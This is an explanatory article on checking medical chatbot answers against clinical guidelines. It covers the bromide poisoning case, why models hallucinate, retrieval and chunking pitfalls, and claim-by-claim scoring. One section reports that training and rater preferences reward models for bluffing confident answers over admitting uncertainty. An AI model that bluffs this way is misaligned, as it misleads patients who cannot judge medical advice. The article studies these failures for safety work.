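# Detecting hallucinations in clinical chatbots by checking their answers against medical guidelines

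## What counts as a hallucination when the standard is a clinical guideline?

Patients and clinicians ask medical questions of chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write text by processing huge amounts of it. Some answers contain hallucinations, which are plausible statements that are false or that no reliable source supports. Guideline checking is a family of automatic methods for finding hallucinations by comparing the statements in an answer with a clinical practice guideline, a published set of recommendations for care. The checker, often a language model itself, flags statements that disagree with the guideline, though both the checker and the guideline can be wrong.

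### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one of the best documented cases of harm after chatbot advice. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), noticed that the literature only discussed cutting down on sodium, and decided to cut out the chloride. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought on the internet. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per liter, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He recovered over a three-week stay.

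The evidence for the chatbot's role is much weaker. The man told his doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride. They never saw the conversation, and inferred from the dates alone that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They suspected the answer was about some other purpose, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply included bromide and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The news site 404 Media got a similar result in August 2025, according to Futurism's *Bro Moment*. ChatGPT listed sodium bromide and asked for context, but gave no warning. In response to questions for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, pointed to its terms of service, under which its products are not for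 diagnosis or treatment. Chatbots have changed since. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) put the man's question to four of them in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, though he criticized omissions, meaning necessary advice that an answer leaves out.

So nobody can show that a model told this man to eat bromide. The claim "bromide can replace chloride" is true in some chemical contexts but false as an answer about food. The European review *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* lists drowsiness and skin rashes among the effects in adults at high intakes. A checker that assesses the claim without the question it answers could reasonably accept it.

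### Why a confident tone means little

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the prompt and the text so far. For a prompt x and an answer y of m tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The probability that a language model assigns to an answer does not measure whether the answer is true. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* describes hallucinations as outputs that depart from the facts but often still have a high probability.

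In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model would produce errors even if every sentence it learned from were correct. They treat the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms that are usually small. The classifier does worst on arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training. A drug threshold that appears in one table of one recent guideline is probably more like a birthday than a spelling rule, which follows a pattern the model can learn.

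Later training can reduce such errors, but it also rewards bluffing. Most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences makes the model favor such answers too.

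An operator can also set a chatbot's tone through its instructions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 160 cardiology questions and told it not to hedge or add disclaimers, because hedged wording can hide errors from a checker. This instruction applied to both right and wrong answers. A cardiologist might still be able to tell them apart, but patients often can't because, as Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) point out in *Do No Harm?*, patients lack the medical knowledge to judge the advice.

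### Contradicting a source and contradicting medicine

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults, and an output can have either without the other. Ogundoyin and colleagues call them failures of faithfulness, where the output departs from what the user supplied, and failures of factuality, where it departs from what is true.

Work on clinical notes mostly tests faithfulness to the source. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare notes written by GPT-4 with transcripts of the consultations. They counted any sentence without evidence in the transcript as a hallucination, and found 191 among 12,999 sentences (1.47%). *CuraView* (2026) applies a similar test to hospital discharge summaries and gives the example of "pneumonia" turning into "tuberculosis". Such a summary could describe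 tuberculosis accurately and still be wrong about the patient. Conversely, if a doctor misstates a dose during a consultation and the note repeats it, the note is faithful but the dose is wrong. The grading rules in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) therefore require a claim to be both faithful to its source and medically correct.

The older terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination" cause more confusion than they remove, because "extrinsic" has been defined in different ways. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), an extrinsic hallucination is any information absent from the source, even if it is correct. Kalai and colleagues use the same term for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which excludes correct additions. In *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and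 healthcare*, Heydari and Alavi (2026) reviewed 21 publications and found no consensus on a definition, which they warn makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

Guideline checking tests faithfulness, meaning whether a statement agrees with a passage of the guideline, but its users want to know whether the statement is true. The guideline stands in for medical knowledge, and how well it does so depends on how it was developed.

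### What a guideline is

The US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines clinical practice guidelines as statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care, informed by a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. Medical specialty societies write many of them, and public bodies, patient advocacy groups, health plans and companies write others. According to *How to Interpret and Use a Clinical Practice Guideline or Recommendation*, by Brignardello-Petersen, Carrasco-Labra and Guyatt, a panel of experts typically first sets the questions that guide the search for evidence.

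Many guidelines give each recommendation two grades. The class of recommendation expresses how strongly the panel advises an action. In the European Society of Cardiology's system, Class I means doctors should do it, Class IIa means they should consider it, Class IIb means they may consider it, and Class III means they should not do it. The level of evidence ranges from A, for several randomized trials, to C, for expert opinion. The grades matter as much as the medical content. According to the American Heart Association, the 2025 US blood pressure guideline gives a weak Class 2b recommendation to renal denervation, a procedure on the nerves of the kidney, for high blood pressure that resists treatment. It gives a Class 1 recommendation to an evaluation by a multidisciplinary team when doctors are considering the procedure. An answer that swapped these two grades would be misleading even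 if all its medical terms were correct.

Other bodies use other scales. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, strongly recommends eating less sodium but only conditionally recommends replacing the table salt people still use with a lower-sodium substitute. Even specialists blur this distinction. The letter *Salt substitutes and misrepresentation of WHO recommendations* (2025) criticizes two authors in a public health journal for doing so.

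Guidelines appeal to people who build checkers because, as Masimov and colleagues argue, a claim about a class or a threshold can in principle be compared with a specific table row. They are much less reliable as a measure of truth. The Institute of Medicine cited a study that found good and consistent scientific evidence for only 29% of the recommendations from an American college of obstetricians. The Institute also found that different organizations often issue conflicting recommendations, and that many guidelines do not address patients with several diseases at once.

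### Hallucination and guideline departure

A guideline departure is a statement that contradicts the applicable guideline's recommendation, whether or not the statement is false. A statement can therefore be a guideline departure, a hallucination, both, or neither.

| | Does not contradict the guideline | Contradicts the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Many adults with high blood pressure can use a potassium-based salt substitute." The 2025 US guideline recommends these products, with exceptions. | "Parents of high-risk infants should not wait until age 3 to introduce peanut." US advice from 2000 was to wait. |
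| **False** | "Sodium bromide can replace table salt in food." WHO's recommendation on salt substitutes does not cover it. | "Kidney disease makes no difference to the safety of potassium-based salt substitutes." The 2025 US guideline makes an exception for it. |

The salt examples on the diagonal from top left to bottom right are the easy ones. The recommendation itself, as quoted in the American Medical Association's summary *New BP guideline*, includes the exception for chronic kidney disease and for drugs that reduce potassium excretion. A checker given that passage should accept the true statement and flag the false one.

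A checker can apply its guideline correctly and still mislead the reader if the guideline is out of date, as happened with advice on peanuts. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised delaying peanut until age 3 in high-risk infants, according to Allergic Living's *Early Peanut Introduction Linked to Drop in Child Food Allergies* (2025). Guidance from 2015 reversed this and recommended peanut from as early as four months. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025), by the allergist David Hill and colleagues, tracked diagnoses in the health records of US pediatric practices. Peanut allergy among children under about 3 fell by more than 27% after the 2015 guidance and by more than 40% after its expansion in 2017, according to PBS's *Advice to feed babies peanuts early and often helped thousands of kids*. The allergist Hugh Sampson told Allergic Living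 that better diagnosis may explain part of the fall, and that larger studies in Australia and Sweden found no significant reduction. Both allergists support early introduction despite the dispute over how much the new guidance achieved, and a checker still using the 2000 text would flag their advice.

The bromide claim shows the opposite failure. WHO's recommendation covers products in which potassium replaces part of the sodium, as The George Institute's *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025) explains, so it does not address replacing the chloride with bromide. A careful checker can conclude only that the evidence does not settle the claim. If the system treats that result as a pass, it will accept a false claim.

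Studies differ in whether they separate these cases. When Masimov and colleagues audited their checker's flags by hand, they gave separate labels to claims that another source supported and claims that followed a different version of the guideline. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts "false or outdated" medical facts into a single category.

If a chatbot misstates a guideline, its answer both departs from the guideline and is false. For example, an answer that presents a Class IIa recommendation as Class I is false because the guideline is the final authority on its own recommendations. Models do misstate guidelines in this way. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a type of error in which a model presents a wrong treatment as established knowledge or guideline consensus. In its example, a chatbot tells a patient with acute diverticulitis, an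 inflammation of the bowel, that he needs part of his colon removed.

### When the check takes place

A system can run the check before anyone sees the answer. In the experiment by Masimov and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote an answer and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini divided it into claims, the smallest self-contained statements that can be checked separately. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim about the guideline with retrieved passages, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as refuted, for up to three rounds. In a live service, the reader would have to wait for these steps to finish.

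Alternatively, the service can show the answer immediately and add a warning shortly afterwards, but some people will already have read the unchecked text and perhaps acted on it. Staff can also review stored conversations days or weeks later. That is too late for an urgent mistake, but it may expose an error that a model is repeating to thousands of users. Even a slow review might have helped the man with the bromide, who kept up his diet for three months, if the service had saved his conversation, had a way to reach him, and used a source that covered bromide.

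### The arithmetic of rare errors

Wherever the check is placed, most of the claims it examines will be correct, and this strongly affects how likely a flagged claim is to be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong. This rate of 2% is close to the 1.47% of sentences that Asgari and colleagues found to be wrong in clinical notes. Suppose also that the checker flags 50% of the wrong claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 98% of the correct claims unflagged (its specificity).

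| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong claims** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Correct claims** | about 20 | about 960 | 980 |
| **All claims** | about 30 | about 970 | 1,000 |

The 20 or so correct claims in the flagged column are false alarms: 2% of 980 is 19.6. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are in fact wrong, here 10 out of 29.6, or about a third. In general,

precision = (sensitivity × share wrong) ÷ (sensitivity × share wrong + (1 − specificity) × share correct)

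Even with a specificity of 98%, two flags in three are mistaken. If answers contain ten claims each and the flags fall independently, about one answer in four will have at least one flag. The absence of a flag is only mildly reassuring, since it lowers the chance that a claim is wrong from 2% to about 1%.

Precision would rise to about 51% if sensitivity rose to 100%, or if specificity rose to 99% and sensitivity stayed at 50%. Raising sensitivity would be much better for patients, because the checker would catch all 20 errors instead of 10.

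Precision also depends on the share of test claims that are wrong, so published figures are easy to misread. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses a deliberately balanced set of 260 items, of which 131 are prompts chosen because they made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. On a set with that share of errors, the checker in the example would reach a precision of about 96% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

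## How is a guideline turned into something a machine can check against?

Some of a checker's mistakes arise when its developers turn the guideline into a knowledge base, the stored text and tables that the checker searches. Medical societies lay out guidelines for human readers, often as PDFs of a hundred pages or more, and software can easily lose the meaning conveyed by the layout.

### From a PDF table to a searchable record

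US heart guidelines print recommendations in tables, with separate columns for the class, the level of evidence and the wording. In the 2025 US blood pressure guideline, for example, renal denervation is Class 2b and the team evaluation beforehand is Class 1.

The first step is to extract the text. A PDF mainly records the position of each character on the page, so a program has to work out which characters form a row. If a table lists two recommendations beside their grades, a program that reads down the columns outputs the grades "2b" and "1" together, followed by the two recommendations, and a later step can attach the wrong grade to each. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2025), in *Clean & Clear*, corrected such text by hand after extracting hospital guidelines from PDF files. Some publishers spare developers much of this work. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE)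 supplies its guidelines in XML, a format that can mark headings, lists and tables explicitly. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, downloaded 300 NICE guidelines in July 2025.

Software then splits the text into passages. Lewis and colleagues first cut at the main headings. They then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, with a 50-token overlap between neighbors, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens. The 300 guidelines averaged 9,611 words each and became 10,195 passages.

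Next, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers (between 1,024 and 3,072 of them in the models that Lewis and colleagues tried). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question or claim arrives, the same model turns it into a vector as well, and the system ranks the passages by cosine similarity. For a claim with vector a and a passage with vector b, this is

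cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each vector had two numbers instead of thousands, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

Cosine similarity roughly measures whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether they agree. "Doctors should offer renal denervation" and "doctors should not offer renal denervation" will usually have very similar vectors. The search can find the right passage, but a separate step has to decide whether that passage supports the claim. A high similarity score also does not guarantee a good search. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared three embedding models on guideline questions. The model with the highest average similarity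 between the question and the top passage (0.76) retrieved 65% of the words in the reference answers, while another that averaged 0.65 retrieved 84%.

Embeddings can also blur rare terms such as drug names, so many systems add a keyword search. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, used both kinds of search on a 156-page German guideline on oral cancer. They merged the two ranked lists by adding up 1 ÷ (60 + rank) for each passage, so a passage ranked first in one list and third in the other scored 1/61 + 1/63. Another model reordered the 20 highest-scoring passages, and the top five went to the language model.

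These searches work well on their own test questions. Vollmer and colleagues measured a recall of 92% for the top five passages. In Lewis and colleagues' test, the right passage came first for 81% of 7,901 queries and was in the top ten for 99.1%. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of health care systems that use retrieval, and only 47 (29.9%) had tested retrieval separately. In the others, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from the search or from the model.

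Finally, developers attach labels to each passage. A record for the renal denervation recommendation might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Guideline** | US blood pressure guideline |
| **Version** | 2025 |
| **Section** | Renal denervation |
| **Population** | Patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment |
| **Action** | Renal denervation |
| **Class of recommendation** | 2b (weak) |
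| **Linked recommendation** | Evaluation by a multidisciplinary team (Class 1) |

Labels let the system filter its search, for example to only the current version of a guideline. Masimov and colleagues measured the effects of filters and of passage size in their cardiology study.

### When a recommendation loses its population or grade

The same guideline's advice on potassium-based salt substitutes has an exception for people who have kidney disease or take certain drugs. If the text is split just before the exception, a checker that retrieves only the first passage will accept the claim that anyone with high blood pressure can use these products, and may flag a correct warning about kidney disease as unsupported. Overlapping passages help if the exception is in the next sentence, but not if it is in a footnote or a table two pages away.

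In their 2025 study, Ive and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding the section name to the start of every line, so that each line kept its context when it appeared alone. Tables remained a difficulty in their later work, which covered only text. One answer about when patients with a kidney stone can go home left out the criteria on the stone's size and position because those were in a separate table. The researchers judged this omission minor because a doctor could look up the table, but an automatic checker without the table could not do so.

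A grade can also lose its meaning without its scale. In the German cancer guideline, "A" marks a strong recommendation, worded with "shall". In the European cardiology system, "A" describes the evidence, and a recommendation can have level A evidence and still be weak. If a record contains only the letter "A", a checker that covers both guidelines can't determine whether the recommendation is strong.

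### Passages, records and decision logic

Developers can store a guideline as free-text passages, as records with separate fields, or as a computer-interpretable guideline, which expresses the recommendations as logical rules that a program can apply to a patient's data.

| | What it can check | What it costs to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-text passages** | Whether a passage supports a claim, in the judgment of a language model | Little: developers rerun the software on each new edition |
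| **Structured records** | Exact values such as a grade or threshold, and changes between editions | More: people have to compare the extracted fields with the original |
| **Decision logic** | Whether a recommendation applies to a given patient, including exclusions | Most: people have to translate every condition into a rule and retest the rules after each change |

Ta, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Models for Cancer Clinical Practice Guidelines*, turned the treatment flowcharts of a US cancer network into structured records. For four cancers, their program extracted 2,329 boxes and made 25 errors in forming the boxes and 44 in connecting them. The connection errors are more worrying, because the arrows show which patients should get which treatment. The program also compares editions by scoring the similarity of each pair of boxes from 0 to 100, based on how many characters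 changed. It treats a score of 95 or more as the same content. This is risky for medical text, because if one digit of a blood pressure threshold changes in a 100-character recommendation, the score will be about 99 and the program will report no change.

Records can also be harder to search than prose. Ta and colleagues' system answered 18 of 22 lung cancer questions correctly from the guideline's discussion text but only 12 from the flowcharts. The researchers attributed the difference to the terse wording of the flowchart boxes. The system used Llama 2, which many other models have since surpassed.

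Decision logic should be best at handling populations and exceptions, but few people use it. Ta and colleagues suggest this is because guidelines are hard to convert and tools are scarce. Language models can now do much of the conversion. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system in which a language model writes the rules and another program applies them. For the salt substitute advice, the trigger would be high blood pressure, and the exclusion would be kidney disease or one of the drugs. The program gives every condition one of four values: entailed by what the patient said, contradicted by it, both, or unknown. If an exclusion is entailed, the program drops the recommendation. If the evidence for it conflicts, the match stays unresolved.

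However, an unknown exclusion does not block a match. If a patient never mentions their kidneys, the program will still match the salt advice to them. Language models in the role of specialists screen the matches afterwards and might detect the missing information.

Fan and colleagues tested VerClin with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. On the hard version, VerClin scored 50.4 and ordinary retrieval of five passages scored 45.7. On the professional version, the scores were 74.4 and 69.9. The two methods tied on a third benchmark. These gains are weak evidence of how VerClin would perform with real guidelines, because the researchers took the "guidelines" from HealthBench's grading criteria and refined the rules using failures on the same benchmarks they used for testing. They also abandoned one rerun because it would have needed about 36,000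 more judgments by a language model.

### Copying guideline text instead of rewriting it

A model can still misreport a passage it has been given. Vollmer and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about oral cancer with and without passages from the guideline. A language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found hallucinations in 42% of answers without the passages and 4% with them. Systems that only copy guideline text are meant to eliminate the remaining hallucinations.

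In *SafeLLM*, Ive and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on three sets of documents: 96 questions on short acute-care guidelines from University College London Hospital (UCLH), 50 on longer cancer guidelines from an NHS trust in Somerset, and 500 on NICE guidelines. GPT-4o-mini wrote the NICE questions and experts reviewed them. In every method, the model first picks the one guideline that best fits the question. It then does one of the following:

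- **Copying:** the model reproduces the relevant sentences word for word.
- **Line selection:** the model outputs only line numbers, and a simple program prints those lines.
- **Drafting first:** one model answers from memory, and another finds guideline sentences that support, extend or correct the draft.
- **Minimal safe set:** the model copies the fewest sentences that answer the question and cover safety.

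Only line selection guarantees that every printed word comes from the guideline, because the other methods rely on the model to copy accurately. The results for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the UCLH questions were:

| Method | Average length in words | Share of the reference answer's words recovered | Share of output words found in the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | 45 | 83% | 79% |
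| **Line selection** | 109 | 94% | 54% |
| **Drafting first** | 118 | 87% | 42% |
| **Minimal safe set** | 45 | 80% | 74% |

Line selection recovered the most, but its answers were almost three times as long as the reference answers, which averaged 39 words. Some of the difference between line selection and copying may come from the prompts rather than the line numbers. For line selection, the model was instructed to include a line when in doubt, while for copying it was instructed to use as few lines as possible.

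The methods ranked differently on longer documents. On the Somerset guidelines, drafting first recovered the most, at 64% compared with 57% for line selection. All the figures there were low because clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words. On the NICE guidelines, line selection with GPT-5-mini recovered 94%, but its answers averaged 441 words. Drafting first recovered 92% with answers averaging 193 words.

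Three of the researchers, all clinicians, also rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the UCLH questions. They found major omissions in none of the answers from line selection and in 16.7% of those from the minimal safe set. They judged 62.5% of the line-selection answers to be about the right length and content. Copying can prevent invented text, but four of the 96 answers from line selection were irrelevant to the question.

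### ClinicBot's ranking of evidence

Ordinary retrieval puts the passage most similar to the question first, even if it is background text and a formal recommendation ranks lower. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) ranks content by clinical significance instead. The chatbot runs on GPT-4o and uses the American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards. It stores each item as a recommendation, a table of criteria or narrative text, along with its section, identifier and page. A language model first chooses the section that fits the question. The system then collects everything in that section, with recommendations first, tables second and narrative text last.

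This order depends on the type of content, not its grade, so a recommendation based on expert opinion comes before a table of diagnostic thresholds. Choosing a single section is also a weakness, because a question about a drug in pregnancy may need two.

Before ClinicBot shows an answer, a language model checks that every claim cites a recommendation or table row and that every threshold matches the source exactly. Nananukul and Kejriwal's demonstration example contains an error that this check misses. A man has a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL, and ClinicBot tells the doctor that this indicates prediabetes, citing a recommendation that defines the range as 100 to 125. The threshold for diabetes is 126. ClinicBot quoted the range correctly but misclassified the patient, an error that comparing text strings cannot detect.

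In a test of ClinicBot on 30 diabetes questions, 19 answers were fully correct, 10 were incomplete and one was wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal report 96% accuracy by counting the incomplete answers as accurate. They did not compare ClinicBot with ordinary retrieval, so the test does not show whether its ranking helped.

### Old, missing and restricted guidelines

Even a perfect copy of a guideline goes out of date. The diabetes association revises its standards every year, so ClinicBot was an edition behind when Nananukul and Kejriwal demonstrated it in May 2026. The oral cancer guideline that Vollmer and colleagues used dates from March 2021. Cancer guidelines can change several times a year. For example, the breast cancer flowcharts that Ta and colleagues processed were version 4 of 2022.

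Developers create some of the gaps in coverage. Lewis and colleagues retrieved 2,164 documents through NICE's interface but kept only the 300 most comprehensive guidelines, which left out the technology appraisals, in which NICE assesses new medicines for the National Health Service. How a system responds when it finds nothing matters as much as the gap itself. ClinicBot is instructed to reply that the guideline evidence is insufficient. The system in *SafeLLM* is instructed to choose the closest guideline even if none fits, which could produce an exact quotation from the wrong document.

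Licences restrict some of the most useful guidelines. UCLH's are proprietary, so Ive and colleagues could publish their questions but not the guidelines they were based on. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the main experiment. Hospital guidelines also contain details that national ones lack, such as the right team's contact details and antibiotic choices that reflect local resistance. A public chatbot checked against NICE alone could contradict the instructions a London doctor is supposed to follow.

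### When two authorities disagree

US parents face conflicting official advice on childhood vaccines. In September 2025, an advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended against the combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine for children under four (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In January 2026, the CDC changed its whole childhood schedule to resemble Denmark's, according to Techdirt, a news blog that strongly opposes the change. Among other changes, the CDC stopped recommending a yearly flu vaccine for all children and left the decision to parents and doctors.

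The American Academy of Pediatrics' *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) presents a separate schedule, approved by the academy itself, that still recommends flu vaccination every year from the age of six months. The academy and other groups sued over the CDC's changes, which a federal court suspended in March 2026, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The government appealed. President Trump also signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The appeal may succeed, at least in part. In Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*, one appeals judge says he cannot tell what authority the lower court relied on to suspend appointments to the vaccine advisory committee.

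Now suppose a chatbot tells a parent that every healthy two-year-old should have a flu vaccine each year. The verdict depends on the document in the knowledge base:

| Source | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| **The academy's schedule, August 2026** | Supported |
| **The CDC's schedule as changed in January 2026** | Contradicted |
| **The CDC's schedule without the suspended changes** | Supported |

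Filtering for the newest CDC schedule would make this worse, because it would select the January version, which the court has suspended. The record needs a label showing whether a recommendation is in force, and someone has to update that label when a court rules, even if no new guideline has been published.

A guideline also needs a label for its country. Techdirt repeats a Danish official's point that Denmark has universal free health care and fewer serious outcomes from the diseases it does not vaccinate against. Advice that suits Danish children could therefore be wrong for American children, and a checker that searched both countries' guidelines without labels could find support for either country's advice.

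When sources conflict, a checker's output would be more honest if it listed each body's position instead of giving a single verdict. Developers have little evidence on how well this works in practice. Zhao and colleagues found that few studies of systems in or near actual use had examined how those systems handle contradictions.

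## How does a checker test an answer statement by statement?

Once the guideline is searchable, most checkers split the chatbot's answer into claims and look up each one separately, because a single sentence can contain both a fact and an error. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized this approach with biographies written by language models. When people compared the biographies with Wikipedia, they found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported statements.

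FActScore is also the name of their measure. For an answer y with a list of claims A, and a trusted source C, it is

f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in A)

A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 72%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which language models split the text into claims and check each one against retrieved passages. It estimated the scores with an error of less than 2%.

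The measure assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions. Medical advice often fails to meet them. For example, US vaccine schedules contradict each other, and a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong date. The measure also ignores omissions, so a model that says less can score higher.

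A later method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), looks up each claim with Google instead of in a fixed source, according to *HalluLens* (2025). Its accompanying score also accounts for the answer length people prefer, so very short answers lose their advantage. Web search keeps the evidence current, but developers no longer control which edition of a guideline the checker uses, or whether it uses a guideline at all.

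### An answer about blood pressure

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about renal denervation and gets this invented answer:

> Your blood pressure is still high even though you take three drugs. Under the 2025 US guideline, high blood pressure starts at 140/90. People in your position should have renal denervation. A team of specialists should assess you first. Most patients can stop one of their drugs afterwards.

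Suppose also that the knowledge base holds only three passages from that guideline, in paraphrase:

- **Thresholds:** Stage 1 high blood pressure is 130 to 139 mm Hg systolic (the first number) or 80 to 89 diastolic (the second). Stage 2 is at least 140 systolic or at least 90 diastolic.
- **Renal denervation:** The procedure may be reasonable for some patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment (Class 2b).
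- **Team evaluation:** A multidisciplinary team should evaluate patients before they have the procedure (Class 1).

A checker that made no mistakes would produce these results:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient takes three drugs and still has high blood pressure. | The patient's medical record | Depends on the record |
| Under the 2025 US guideline, high blood pressure starts at 140/90. | Thresholds | Contradicted: it starts at 130/80 |
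| Patients whose blood pressure stays high on three drugs should have renal denervation. | Renal denervation | Contradicted: the guideline's advice is much weaker |
| A team of specialists should assess patients before renal denervation. | Team evaluation | Supported |
| Most patients can stop one of their drugs after renal denervation. | None | Impossible to settle |

### Splitting the answer into claims

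A language model first rewrites the answer as a list of claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, but three of the five sentences in the example depend on context. "People in your position" refers back to the first sentence, "first" means before the procedure, and "afterwards" means after it. The claims in the table spell out what these phrases mean. If the model had written only "patients should have renal denervation", the checker would be testing advice that the chatbot never gave.

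*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) examines how splitting goes wrong in medical text. A splitter can invent information, drop a condition, leave a vague reference, repeat a claim or miss one. It can also keep sympathetic remarks that no reference text could confirm, or instructions such as "take ibuprofen", which are hard to compare with the factual sentences in a textbook. One sentence in the paper's data advised that if some tests were rare, the patient might be sent to a specialist. FActScore's method, running on GPT-4o-mini, split this into several claims, including "The tests are rare", which states the condition as a fact.

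MedScore's own splitter also runs on GPT-4o-mini, but its prompt includes the text around each sentence, instructions for avoiding these faults and eight medical examples. Huang and colleagues tested it on answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum where doctors reply to the public. Llama 3.1 had expanded the doctors' replies to make them resemble a chatbot's. The researchers then labeled the claims from three of these answers by hand:

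| Method | Claims extracted | Valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| **FActScore** | 75 | 14 (19%) |
| **MedScore** | 39 | 28 (72%) |
| **VeriScore** | 10 | 9 (90%) |

VeriScore, an earlier method designed to extract only verifiable claims, produced the cleanest list but missed most of the content. Three answers are too few to trust the exact percentages, but the average number of claims per answer across all 300 answers shows the same pattern, with 28.6 for FActScore, 13.6 for MedScore and 3.9 for VeriScore. VeriScore found no claims in 15% of the 300 answers, so a checker that relied on it would have passed those answers without checking them.

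The system then has to separate claims about medicine from claims about the patient. MedScore discards claims about the patient, since a textbook can't be used to check whether a particular person is in pain. A hospital system can compare them with the patient's record. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this without a language model. It breaks a summary and the record into short statements and compares their numbers, negations and order of events.

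A public chatbot usually has only the patient's own account. It should mark the first claim in the example as unchecked instead of passing it, because the advice about renal denervation depends on that claim. If the patient actually takes only one drug, a recommendation for resistant high blood pressure would be the wrong advice, even if it were quoted accurately.

### Finding the right passage

The checker then searches the knowledge base for passages related to each medical claim. MedScore retrieves the five passages closest to the claim from a collection of medical papers and textbooks. The collection originally included Wikipedia, but Huang and colleagues removed it after some searches returned the plots of medical films and television shows.

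An error in a claim can lead the search to a passage that seems to confirm the claim. The threshold claim mentions 140/90, and so does the guideline's definition of stage 2. If the developers had stored the two stages as separate passages, the search might return only the stage 2 passage. The checker would then find the same numbers in the claim and the evidence, and could easily accept the claim.

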